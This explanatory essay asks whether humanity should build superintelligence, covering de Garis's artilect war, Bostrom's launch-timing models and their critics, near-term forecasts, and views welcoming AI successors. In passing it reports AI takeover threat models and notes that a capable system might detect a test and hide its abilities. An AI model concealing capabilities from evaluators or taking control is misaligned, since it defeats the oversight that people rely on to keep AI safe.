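# Should humanity build artelects, and who should decide?

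## What artelects are and what is to be decided

An artelect is an artificial intellect far more capable than any human. Most people now say superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, and this report uses the two words interchangeably. Nobody has built one. Computer scientists have argued since at least the late 1980s about whether anyone should, mostly as a question for later in the century. By the end of 2026 the question had become much more practical, because leading AI companies were writing openly about superintelligence as something ahead of them and some forecasters thought it could arrive within about a year.

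The word "artelect" comes from Hugo de Garis, an Australian computer scientist who spent much of his career trying to build artificial brains. He spells it "artilect" and used it as early as 1989, in *What If AI Succeeds?* His 2008 paper *The Artilect War* is the best short statement of his view. It describes artilects as "godlike, massively intelligent machines" with a trillion trillion times the mental capacity of a person.

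In his early essays, de Garis reserved the word "artilect" for machines that could redesign themselves in ways their makers could not follow, so a clever machine that stayed obedient did not count. The 2008 definition rests on capability alone, as does the ordinary use of "superintelligence". The difference matters a little now because companies say they want superintelligence that people still control, which would not be an artilect under his early definition.

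### The arithmetic and its limits

The "trillion trillion" comes from comparing processing rates. A human brain has about 100 billion neurons (10¹¹). Each connects to roughly ten thousand others (10⁴), and each connection carries no more than about 10 bits a second. Multiplying these gives 10¹⁶ bit operations a second.

De Garis imagines a handheld machine that stores one bit on every atom, or about 10²⁴ bits in all. If an atom can switch in a femtosecond (a quadrillionth of a second), each one switches 10¹⁵ times a second, for a total of 10³⁹ switches a second. The paper rounds this to 10⁴⁰, which gives the factor of 10²⁴ over the brain. Without the rounding the factor is 10²³, but a factor of ten hardly matters at this scale. A machine the size of an asteroid would reach 10⁵² switches a second, equivalent to 10³⁶ brains.

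A more important problem is that the sum counts only bit operations. A bit operation is one switch changing state, and a machine that only counted upwards could perform a huge number of them without understanding anything. De Garis partly concedes this when he remarks that the best supercomputers of 2008 were close to the brain's processing rate and yet "far from being intelligent by human standards". His argument that fast machines will lead to godlike ones depends on neuroscientists first finding out how the brain uses its circuits. So the calculation gives, at best, a rough upper limit on how much computing a lump of matter could do, and doesn't show how that computing would produce intelligence.

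De Garis's engineering forecasts have been poor. He extended Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every year or two, to predict one bit per atom "by about 2020". No one had built the handheld machine by then, and no one can build one now. *Hugo de Garis*, a profile by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, quotes an earlier prediction, made when de Garis was 54, of trillions of trillions of molecular-scale circuits in 20 years. That meant the early 2020s, and those circuits did not arrive either.

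He was also wrong about the method, at least so far. He thought that real AI would have to wait for detailed brain scans, and that engineers would breed artilects with genetic algorithms (programs that generate designs, keep the fittest and vary them again) and run them on quantum computers. Today's strongest systems run on conventional chips, and brain scans contributed little to their development. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes two stages of training. A language model first learns to compress the information in text, then learns through reinforcement learning to do things such as solve science problems and write code.

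These failed predictions are a good reason to distrust dates extrapolated from hardware trends, but they give little reason to think artelects are impossible. If anything, they are a reason to think artelects possible, since AI has advanced a great deal on far less powerful hardware than de Garis thought it would need.

### Cosmists, Terrans and Cyborgs

De Garis cared about the hardware mainly because he expected it to start a dispute, which he calls the "species dominance" debate. He thinks this debate will shape politics in this century as the question of who should own capital did in the last two. He sorts people into three camps.

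Cosmists want humanity to build artilects, in part because they see creating higher beings as humanity's purpose. De Garis argues that Cosmists would be hard to stop because curiosity is in human nature, the artificial-brain industry would become the world's largest, and no defence ministry could let a rival get ahead. Terrans oppose building artilects because they fear that a sufficiently superior one might come to see people as pests, and that nobody could rule this out in advance because such complex machines would be unpredictable. Cyborgs want to become artilects themselves by adding components to their own brains. Some hope this would end the dispute, but De Garis expects it to intensify the dispute, since an advanced cyborg and an artilect look much the same to a Terran.

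He then predicts a war. As household robots close the gap with human intelligence, political parties form around the camps and the dispute turns violent. People assassinate company heads and burn robot factories. The Terrans see that it will be too late to fight artilects once they exist, so they seize power and try to exterminate the Cosmists and Cyborgs. The Cosmists have been expecting this and are armed. De Garis expects the war in the second half of the century, with billions dead, which he calls "gigadeath".

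That number is an extrapolation from three points: about 1 million dead in the Napoleonic wars, 20 million in the First World War and 50–100 million in the Second. Deaths rose about twentyfold in the century before 1918, and another twentyfold rise from 1945 gives 1–2 billion by 2045. But no war since 1945 has killed nearly as many people as the Second World War, so the curve has had no new point for eighty years. Even if the curve were sound, it could only estimate how many people a great war might kill, not whether one will happen or whether artilects would be the cause.

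The same starting assumptions can also lead to a calmer forecast. Finney (1997), in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, summarised an early version of the forecast in which the Cosmists flee into space to build their machines and the Terrans pursue them. Finney compared it with the view of the roboticist Hans Moravec, who also imagined AIs in space but thought they would leave the Earth alone for some time.

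Critics objected to different parts of the story. Goertzel admired the engineering but found the political forecast much less convincing, and suspected that any new world war would be about religion, money and national pride. He still called the underlying dilemma "real and inescapable". Malcolm (2000), in *Why robots won't rule the world*, thought all arguments that robots will take over were silly.

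Whitby (2000), in *The supposed inevitability of robot domination*, gave a more careful reply, accepting that machines could come to dominate people but seeing no reason to think it inevitable. Whitby argues that intelligence is not the same as power, since the cleverest people do not run human societies. Writers also tend to assume that capable machines would want to dominate, and Whitby says de Garis describes the motives of pro-robot humans instead of explaining the machines' own. This seems right as a criticism of inevitability. It is a weaker objection to the Terran position, which requires only a serious chance of disaster, and weaker still against the war forecast, which requires only that enough people are frightened. The comparison with human politics is also weak, because the differences in intelligence between people are small next to the gap de Garis had in mind.

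In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, the religion scholar Geraci (2010) places de Garis among writers whose forecasts follow the pattern of Jewish and Christian apocalypse. They predict an inevitable and morally good passage from flawed bodies to a transcendent new world. De Garis would probably not object to the comparison, since he has described Cosmism as a "scientist's religion" himself. The resemblance is a reason to examine words like "destiny" and "inevitable" closely, but it can't establish whether the forecasts are true. Geraci says explicitly that the religious reading holds whether or not the predictions are accurate.

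### How near the matter is in December 2026

De Garis also expected the debate too early. *Hugo de Garis on AI* (Danaylov, 2012) reports that he expected species dominance to be a mainstream issue by 2014, helped by a Hollywood film. The 2020s would be a better date. By November 2026, a defence news site was running *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), an article about experts who thought superintelligent AI might arrive the following year.

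OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman signed on 30 November 2026, calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and looks ahead to superintelligence, but proposes limits on how far it may exceed people. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, the two also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future. Faisal also reports their view that even perfectly aligned AI (AI that reliably pursues what its makers intend) might be beyond control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* states that AI systems have begun to automate more of the work of building themselves.

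That last point drives the newest forecasts. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses two milestones. A "Superhuman AI Researcher" exists, roughly, when a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than employ the best human team in the world without AI. "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, which puts it at or near the threshold of an artelect, though far below de Garis's figure of a trillion trillion. All the forecasters think the first will likely arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, and they give a 35–65% chance that the second will arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of them gave the first only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

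The main cause of the shift was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, but would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues infer from this that AI sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even under their most aggressive earlier model, the chance of reaching that level by November was less than 4%. They then ran several extrapolations, most of which put the arrival of the automated researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028.

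The methods agree reasonably well, but they are not independent, since most rely on METR's estimate or on figures from inside Anthropic. Outsiders can't properly check METR's estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says that much of that evidence had several plausible readings. The forecasters also wrote in a hurry, warned of possible errors and had just seen their own model fail.

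Other people give different timelines. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, that the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, and that there are many sceptics. A reader who doubts the 2027 date can still treat the decision as a current one, because even 2030 is soon given how long governments usually take to decide anything this large.

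Humanity might also build an artelect without anyone clearly choosing to. The worry about automated researchers is recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, which designs better AI again. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that this must not happen without human oversight. If that is the likely path, the real decision is whether to let automated researchers run the next round of development, and who checks their work. That decision comes earlier and looks smaller than a decision to build an artelect.

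### The options

There are four broad courses of action:

- Never build artelects, whatever anyone later learns about making them safe.
- Prohibit them until their would-be builders meet stated conditions, which is close to Christiano's call for a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape.
- Build them at an agreed pace, under limits like those OpenAI proposes or the legal speed limit of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, outlines.
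- Build them as soon as possible and deal with problems as they appear.

Prohibition until conditions hold and building at an agreed pace overlap. A pacing scheme that demands proof of safety before each step prohibits that step until the proof is given, and a prohibition with easy conditions only sets a pace. The difference in practice depends largely on who has to prove what, and on what happens when the evidence is unclear. Making no decision while companies compete leaves them to carry on, which probably ends up close to building as soon as possible, so it is not really a fifth option.

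### Three questions that people run together

De Garis used to end his talks by asking the audience whether humanity should build artilects even though they might wipe humanity out, and the answers usually split about evenly. His question combines three separate issues: whether building artilects is right, who may decide, and how those people should decide.

Whether building artelects is right, who has the authority to decide, and whether the decision is made well are separate questions, and the answer to one doesn't settle the others. If a company built an artelect in secret and it did enormous good, building it might have been right, but the company would still have had no authority to risk everyone else's lives. An elected parliament might have that authority and still approve a disaster. People with every right to decide can also do it badly, in a rush or on half the evidence. De Garis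 lists the Terran complaint that Cosmists selfishly endanger others next to the fear of extinction, but the complaint is about who may impose a risk, and it would keep some force even if the risk were small. His Cosmist points about economic and military momentum don't bear on whether building is right, because they only predict that it will happen. OpenAI's statement that "we must make deliberate choices" about the world to come leaves open who "we" are.

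Whether humanity should build artelects depends a lot on whose lives count. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only because of how it affects particular people, in this case those already alive. Human extinction would be terrible because some eight billion people would die, and a long delay would be bad for anyone who died waiting for a cure that an artelect might have found. On an impersonal view, lives that may or may not come to exist also count. Extinction would then mean the loss of all future generations as well, and a ten-year delay seems minor by comparison. Existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, therefore matters far more on the impersonal view. But this view doesn't automatically favour caution, because if artelects could have good lives, those lives might count too.

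Who may decide depends partly on standing, a claim to have one's interests or voice counted in a decision. Someone's interests can count even if they have no voice. In a custody case, for example, a court must weigh a small child's interests, but the child does not decide the case. Similarly, someone could hold that the interests of future people or animals should count in decisions about artelects without thinking that anybody can vote on their behalf.

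Legitimacy bears on both who decides and how. A decision is legitimate if those bound by it have reason to accept it even when they disagree. Legitimacy is different from correctness and popularity. People who voted against a government generally pay its taxes, and most think they ought to, because they accept the way the country chose it. The test is hard to apply to artelects because people on the losing side might not get another chance to change the outcome, as they would after an ordinary election.

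## Weighing the risk against the benefit for people now alive

Anyone who counts only people already alive has a strong reason to want an artelect soon. Without some enormous advance in medicine, everyone alive today will be dead in little more than a century. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) is the most detailed attempt to work out how much risk this could justify. It surprised many readers, since Bostrom had done as much as anyone to make extinction from AI a serious subject.

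People who want AI development stopped often compare it to Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks this is misleading because it suggests humanity is safe if it doesn't play. He instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering bypass surgery. Without surgery, the patient faces a small risk of dying each day, which adds up over time. Surgery carries a much larger immediate risk of death, but offers many more healthy years if it works. Humanity already loses about 170,000 people every day, or some 62 million a year. Bostrom expects a superintelligence working for people could cure most of what kills them and restore the old to youthful health. It might also help prevent wars and engineered pandemics.

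### Launching now or never

Suppose the only choice is between launching a superintelligence today and never launching one. Bostrom assumes that without it the average person has 40 years left, which is roughly world life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). He imagines that with it, medicine would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the level of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. At that risk, a person would live about another 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007).

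Let x be the probability that launching kills everyone at once. Launching then gives an average of (1 − x) × 1,400 years, and never launching gives 40. Launching gives more if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 0.97.

So launching raises life expectancy if the risk of universal death is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, for a total of 60, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

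The general rule also allows for life getting better. Let m₀ be the yearly chance of dying before launch and m₁ the yearly chance after a successful launch. Let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. A person with a constant yearly risk m lives 1/m years on average, so the quality-weighted value of a life is q/m. Launching is better if (1 − x) × q₁/m₁ is greater than q₀/m₀, which rearranges to

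x < 1 − (q₀ · m₁)/(q₁ · m₀).

With 40 and 1,400 years, m₀ is 0.025 and m₁ is about 0.000714. If life after launch is twice as good, q₀ is 1 and q₁ is 2, so the limit is 1 − 0.000714/0.05, or 98.6%. Doubling the quality barely changes the limit here because the extra years already account for most of the benefit. In the 60-year case, it raises the limit from 33% to 67%.

These limits are only break-even points. At a risk of 96%, launching gives an average of 56 years instead of 40, but that average combines a 4% chance of 1,400 years with a 96% chance of dying at once. Under the version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that Bostrom posted on the forum LessWrong, a critic wrote that the model makes a 97% risk acceptable. Bostrom replied that this would be a highly misleading way to put it, because the model shows only that launching raises life expectancy up to that level of risk,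 under the stated assumptions, and leaves out a lot that matters.

### How long to wait

One thing it ignores is the option of launching later. Waiting gives safety researchers time to bring the risk down, but people go on dying in the meantime. In Bostrom's timing model the risk starts at p₀ and falls by the same proportion each year. If it falls by a fraction g a year, the continuous rate of decline is r = −ln(1 − g), and the risk after t years is p₀e^(−rt). Expected years of life then have two parts, the years people live before the launch and the years they can expect afterwards if they survive both the wait and the launch:

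E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) · (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁.

The launch date that makes this as large as possible is

t* = (1/r) · ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

or today, if the term in square brackets is 1 or less. Rearranging gives a simpler rule, which is to launch once the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). That is about 69% if the risk falls by 1% a year, 19% if it falls by 10% a year and 3% if it halves every year.

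The best waits for a range of starting risks are:

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 16.9 years |
| 1% | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

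(Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years where this one has 31.4, a slip that a reader found by rerunning the model.)

An early launch is better if safety work progresses either very quickly or very slowly. Very fast progress removes most of the risk within a year or two, while with almost no progress, people die waiting for a launch that is hardly any safer. A long wait makes sense when the risk is high and progress is slow but real.

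However, the model overstates how many people would die during a short wait. It turns an average of 40 remaining years into a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year. In fact, 62 million people die each year, less than 0.8% of the world's population. The actual rate is lower because most people are fairly young and will die decades from now. If a 20% risk falls by 10% a year, using 0.8% in Bostrom's formula lengthens the best wait from eight months to almost eleven years. That is somewhat too long, because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. The correction also matters less in his later models, where impatience for a better life is another reason to hurry. Still, it is a large change, and it favors waiting longer even if only people now alive count.

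### Discounting, diminishing value and the worse off

The basic model values a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. Many people care less about the distant future, and economists represent this with a discount rate. At 3% a year, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth of a year now. The 1,400 years are then worth about 33 years and the 40 years about 18, so the possible gain is worth less than twice what people would be risking.

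This changes the break-even risk substantially. In the table below, the undiscounted figures are Bostrom's, and the rest come from applying his later assumptions to the same choice between launching now and never launching.

| Years expected after a successful launch | Further assumptions | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | none | 97% |
| 1,400 | 3% discount rate | 44% |
| 1,400 | 3% discount rate, life twice as good | 72% |
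| 1,400 | the same, with diminishing value of extra years | 61% |
| 60 | none | 33% |
| 60 | 3% discount rate | 15% |

A higher discount rate usually favors waiting, but it can also favor launching sooner. If life after launch is no better than life now, a higher rate delays the best launch date, because the distant years that justify the gamble count for less. If life after launch is much better, a higher rate brings that date forward, because impatient people want the better life sooner. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year and life twice as good after launch, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% shortens the best wait from 7.7 years to 5.7.

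The promise of a wonderful life can also justify only so much haste, because the better that life would be, the more there is to lose by failing to reach it. With a 3% discount rate and a risk that falls by 10% a year, even an infinitely good future would justify launching today only if the risk were below about 34%.

Most people also value each extra year of life less the more years they already expect to have. Bostrom points out that few would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. He models this with a standard curve from health economics, which makes the best launch date somewhat later. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best choice changes from launching now to waiting about a year, when the risk would still be about 18%. If the risk starts at 50%, the best time to launch is when it has fallen to about 21%. If safety work halves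 the risk every year, it is best to wait until the risk is around 4%.

Giving priority to the worse off makes the best launch date earlier, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and many of them can't wait long. Bostrom considers an opposing view, the "full cup", on which dying before about seventy is bad but living much longer adds little. On that view a later launch would be better, because the young would have a normal life to lose and not much to gain. He rejects this view, arguing that people are wary of very long lives mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most a month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is decent evidence that old people value the lives they have, but not much evidence about the value of living for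 many centuries.

### Moving fast, then pausing

In his later models, Bostrom separates the time before a superintelligence is technically possible from any deliberate pause between then and its release. He expects safety work to go fastest early in the pause, when researchers can study the actual system and use it to help them. In his main scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then by 25% over the next year, by 5% or 10% a year for the next five years, and by 2% a year after that. The first two periods cut the risk roughly in half.

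The best pause is usually between a few months and a few years. If the forecasters who expect automated AI researchers in 2027 are about right, the most relevant scenarios are those in which the system is available almost immediately. In these, the best pause is 1.3 years for a starting risk of 20% and 6.3 years for 80%. When Bostrom lets the decision-maker change the first period too, it is often best to speed it up to reach the stage of fast safety progress sooner.

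The specific waiting times deserve little weight. Many are exactly 1.3 or 6.3 years, the points at which Bostrom assumed that safety progress would slow down. The model's results therefore mostly amount to ending the wait when safety progress slows, and no one knows when that would be. The case for speeding up is even weaker because it depends on the burst of progress happening.

Testing might help to show whether it has. Bostrom adds a version in which developers don't know the true risk but run periodic tests, which a system fails with a probability equal to its risk. They can launch early if the results are good and wait if they are bad. In the first scenario this lowers the average risk at launch only from 22.9% to 20.6%, partly because he assumes the tests are weak. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, raises a more basic problem.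 A capable system might recognise a test and hide what it can do, so the most dangerous systems might pass. Developers can therefore rely on the results only if they already trust the system not to deceive them.

Bostrom also warns that a badly made pause could do more harm than good:

- If it comes too early, people may decide that it was pointless and refuse a later one that would have helped.
- Work may move to less careful developers or to secret programmes, or into the military if there is an exemption for national security.
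- Computer hardware may keep improving, so that AI advances in a dangerous leap when the pause ends.
- Enforcement may require a system of control that pushes the world towards totalitarianism.
- A temporary ban may become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

Bostrom is most comfortable with a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions, because such a pause ends by itself when a rival catches up. By his own account, though, any such lead is only a few months, which is shorter than most of the pauses his models favour. He gives no probabilities for the ways a pause could fail, so they are reasons to design a pause carefully but can't show that pausing is worse than carrying on. He says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

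### How solid the extra years are

The argument depends heavily on superintelligence making people live far longer. Bostrom concedes that he chose the figure of 1,400 years "somewhat arbitrarily", to show that life expectancy can rise even at high levels of risk. He adds that in the later models, with discounting and diminishing value, even a billion-year life would not justify launching immediately in every ordinary case. This is true, but a good part of the benefit in those models comes from another assumption, that life would be twice as good.

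The average also doesn't show who gets the extra years. Suppose only one person in ten received the new treatments. The average after a successful launch would be 176 years, and the break-even risk would still be about 77%. But nine people in ten would risk being killed without gaining any years. Bostrom discusses how the best date differs between old and young or rich and poor, but leaves aside who would share in the benefits.

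Ordinary medicine might also provide some of the extra years. Bostrom accepts that an anti-ageing breakthrough without superintelligence could push the best launch date back considerably. If the system is available now and the risk is 80%, the best pause grows from 6.3 years to 18 if mortality first drops to the 1,400-year level, and to almost 34 if the discount rate is also halved. A commenter on LessWrong complained that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. The complaint seems fair, because less advanced AI might produce one, which would bring much of the benefit without most of the risk.

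Finally, in the models, failure means death and never anything worse. Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, which would make a higher chance of misalignment tolerable. One reader pointed out that failure might instead leave many people in permanent servitude, under a machine or whoever controls it. If such lives were worse than death, the tolerable risk would be lower.

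### What life-years leave out

The alignment researcher Jan Kulveit objected that a count of life-years leaves out other things people want. They want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and some want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours waiting but concern for ageing parents favours hurrying, and that AI could help people understand the world better. He thought the wish for the world not to end belonged in a separate analysis of how to minimise existential risk, which he had put off and might never write.

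The reply about parents has some force, but the last reply doesn't work very well. A living person who wants humanity to continue has that wish now, and a launch that kills everyone would defeat it. That wish should therefore count even for someone who gives no weight to the interests of people who don't yet exist. The surgery comparison makes this easy to miss, because a patient who dies in surgery usually leaves a family and a society behind.

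Even a modest concern for humanity's survival changes the results a lot. One reader reran the basic timing model assuming people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, people who consider only their own life expectancy do best to wait eight months, which gives them an expected 1,120 years of life. Giving up a tenth leaves 1,008 years and allows a wait of 11 years, which reduces the risk of killing everyone from 19% to about 6%. Many people would probably accept that trade, even if they care much more about themselves and their families than about anyone in the distant future.

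Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected to considering only living people. By the same reasoning, he argued, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. He also complained that Bostrom often leaves out the "if" and writes as though the surgery comparison were simply correct. Bostrom replied that the person-affecting view isn't his overall position, but that he thinks it worth studying as one part of a more complicated ethics. He added that governments in practice care far more about their current citizens than about all possible future people. Habryka agreed that governments care less about the future, but said this is very different from being indifferent to extinction as long as everyone now alive is happy.

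Habryka is right about the difference and the wording. His comparison of the view to a sociopath's outlook is less fair, because the view gives equal weight to every living person and doesn't require anyone to be selfish.

Another exchange concerned a footnote in which Bostrom writes that the risk in his model could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. The life-expectancy rule would then treat a 97% chance of killing everyone the same as certainly killing 97% of people so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. A critic said that almost everyone would find the second bargain horrible, and that the first is worse because it will probably leave no one to carry on. Bostrom replied that actively killing people may differ morally from letting technology advance, even when the numbers match, and that the second bargain would create extreme inequality between survivors and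 victims. Both replies are reasonable, but they rely on moral considerations that the rule leaves out.

After Bostrom's paper came out, Häggström returned to the subject in *Full speed ahead!*, where he accuses Bostrom of setting up a position that lets him argue for speed and then, when challenged, say he was only exploring one moral view. Kulveit had predicted that people would quote Bostrom's paper in much the same way, and Bostrom conceded that this was plausible. Häggström also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent, which is a separate matter from whether the gamble is a good one.

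### What level of risk is tolerable

All these calculations need a probability of catastrophe and a rate of safety progress, and nobody knows either. With a 3% discount rate, no improvement in quality and a starting risk of 50%, the best wait is about four years if the risk halves every year, 29 years if it falls by 1% a year, and 142 years if it falls by 0.1% a year. If the risk doesn't fall at all, the best choice is never to launch. Bostrom asks readers to focus on the general patterns rather than the exact numbers. But a government would have to know roughly what the risk was and how fast it was falling before it could use those patterns to decide what to do.

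Uncertainty about the risk doesn't automatically favour waiting. Someone who must choose once, with no chance to learn more, can only go by their best estimate. If another year of research would reveal whether the risk was nearer 5% or 50%, the case for waiting is much stronger, because people can end a mistaken delay at any time but can't undo a fatal launch. The delay would still mean tens of millions more deaths if superintelligence could have prevented them.

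*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) tries to set a limit more directly, by weighing the danger of launching against the other dangers humanity faces while it waits. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept a higher risk. Bostrom's much higher figures fit that pattern, since an individual, unlike humanity, is almost certain to die anyway.

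Häggström's 2025 paper reviews the possible limits, starting with the lowest. A risk of 10⁻³⁰ is too small to worry about, and he thinks crossing a street is more likely to set off a global catastrophe. A risk of one in a million is hard to dismiss, because with eight billion people alive it amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. Counting the 10¹⁶ future people in one of Bostrom's older estimates would raise that to 10 billion, although Häggström now considers it unnecessary to include future lives when everyone alive is at risk. He doesn't treat the 8,000 as decisive either, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses leads to well-known paradoxes.

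The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest extinction risk a person would accept from continued AI development their "Faust parameter". He puts his own at 2%, arguing that many other things threaten humanity and AI might save it from them. Häggström declines to name a figure, but says his is far below the current risk, which he puts in double digits. He thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a system, and that they have failed to do so.

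These limits are so far apart mainly because Bostrom's rule is based on whether a gamble lengthens the average life, while Aaronson's limit is based on when the danger to humanity as a whole becomes too great. Two people who agree that the risk is 20% could still disagree about launching, because 20% is ten times Aaronson's limit and below all but one of the break-even points in the table above.

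A limit on risk also has to cover the whole course of development. Häggström points out that if a 2% risk were acceptable for one new model, it would seem acceptable for the next one and for every rival's model. If each release carried a separate 2% risk of extinction, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

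## Whether more capable successors could justify the loss of humanity

In Bostrom's calculations for people now alive, a launch that kills everyone is a total loss. Cosmists disagree because the artelect would still exist. They think creating it could justify a very high risk to humanity if it mattered enough, and some would accept humanity's disappearance as a fair exchange.

### The Cosmist argument

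De Garis (2001), in *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, wrote that one true artilect would be "worth" a trillion, trillion, trillion human beings. He admitted that this sounds monstrous in human terms, but he thought that never building one would be a greater tragedy than the end of humanity. He also called himself both a Cosmist and a Terran, and wanted humanity to have the chance to stop the project. His argument, written out, is roughly this:

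1. A mind with far greater intelligence has far greater value, or a far larger role in the universe.
2. Humans can build minds far more intelligent than their own.
3. It is right to risk something of lesser value in order to create something of far greater value.
4. So it is right to build artelects, even at the risk of human extinction.

De Garis mostly asserts the claim about value. His closest attempt at defending it is what he later called the "big picture" argument, that 80-year human lives look puny in a universe with a trillion trillion stars. But the size of the universe doesn't make pain or friendship matter less, and an asteroid-sized artelect would also be tiny next to a galaxy.

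His figure also looks like a hardware estimate, since it roughly matches how many brains an asteroid-sized machine would equal in switching speed. By that measure, each of the best supercomputers of 2008 would have been worth about one person, yet nobody thinks scrapping one was equivalent to killing someone. Accepting the figure would also justify almost anything, since a one in 10²⁶ chance of getting a single artilect would be enough to justify killing all eight billion people alive.

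### Replacement without a catastrophe

Derek Shiller makes a more careful argument, based on well-being instead of intelligence, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). He assumes that people will be able to make artificial minds like human ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness, and that leaving out human failings such as cruelty, unfulfillable desires and ageing will be fairly easy.

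Shiller then asks what people owe to future generations. Most agree that it would be wrong to keep heating the planet for a modest economic gain. Yet climate policy affects who meets whom and when they have children, so the people who suffer in the hotter world would never have existed in the cooler one, and no particular person is worse off. If heating the planet is still wrong, he argues, it must be because it leads to worse lives overall, and the same reason favours choices that lead to better lives. He concludes that people should greatly improve life for future generations when they can do so with comparatively little sacrifice, even if this changes who will exist.

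Land, energy and materials are limited, so Shiller argues that humanity should stop having children and make artificial ones if these could live much better than humans on the same resources. He rules out force and suicide. Each human generation could be smaller than the last, and the final humans would have their artificial descendants for company. He leaves open whether this is a duty, saying only that replacing ourselves would be the "good and decent thing" to do.

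Shiller's argument doesn't support the gamble that de Garis describes. Shiller's principle applies only when living people would lose little, and a launch might kill them all. His assumption that makers can choose an artificial mind's character also looks optimistic, because companies now train their models and then test how they behave, rather than selecting their traits directly. Shiller says that sceptics can treat his conclusion as a reason to reject one of his assumptions, and he finds it "very reasonable" to doubt that anyone could know whether an artificial mind is conscious.

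### Present-day defenders of succession

The best-known living defender of AI successors is Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award. In an interview with Patel, he gave four reasons to think succession is inevitable: no government or organisation can impose a single view on humanity, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. Even if all four are true, they support only the prediction that succession will happen.

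Sutton's reasons for welcoming AI successors are closer to the Cosmist idea of a role in the universe. He describes how dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now producing designed minds. In his talk *The future of AI*, he urged people to embrace this step "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". But a later stage isn't automatically a better one. Patel objected that future humans could turn out to be Nazis, and that kinship with them would be no reason to hand them power. Sutton replied that most people already have little influence over events and that the world is in a "pretty bad" state, which doesn't really answer Patel's objection.

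Sutton also told Patel that any change should be voluntary. A launch that might kill people who never agreed to it would not meet that condition. According to *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), an AI Frontiers essay attacking such views, Sutton said on another occasion that human extinction would be OK "if it was really true that we were holding the universe back". Sutton offers no way to find out whether that is true.

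The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella, who organised a 2025 symposium on the "Worthy Successor", holds that a successor must meet a standard of quality. In a news report carried by the Center for Genetics and Society, he describes a worthy successor as an intelligence so powerful and wise that people would "gladly prefer that it (not humanity) determine the future path of life itself". This is a better standard than raw capability, but it still requires people to judge the wisdom of something far cleverer than they are before it is too late to change their minds.

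It is hard to say how common these views are. AI Frontiers cites an estimate by the researcher Andrew Critch that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AI would be morally superior, and another 5% because AI would be fitter to survive. This is one person's impression, not a survey, so it shows at most that the position has some following in the industry.

### Dying out and being gone

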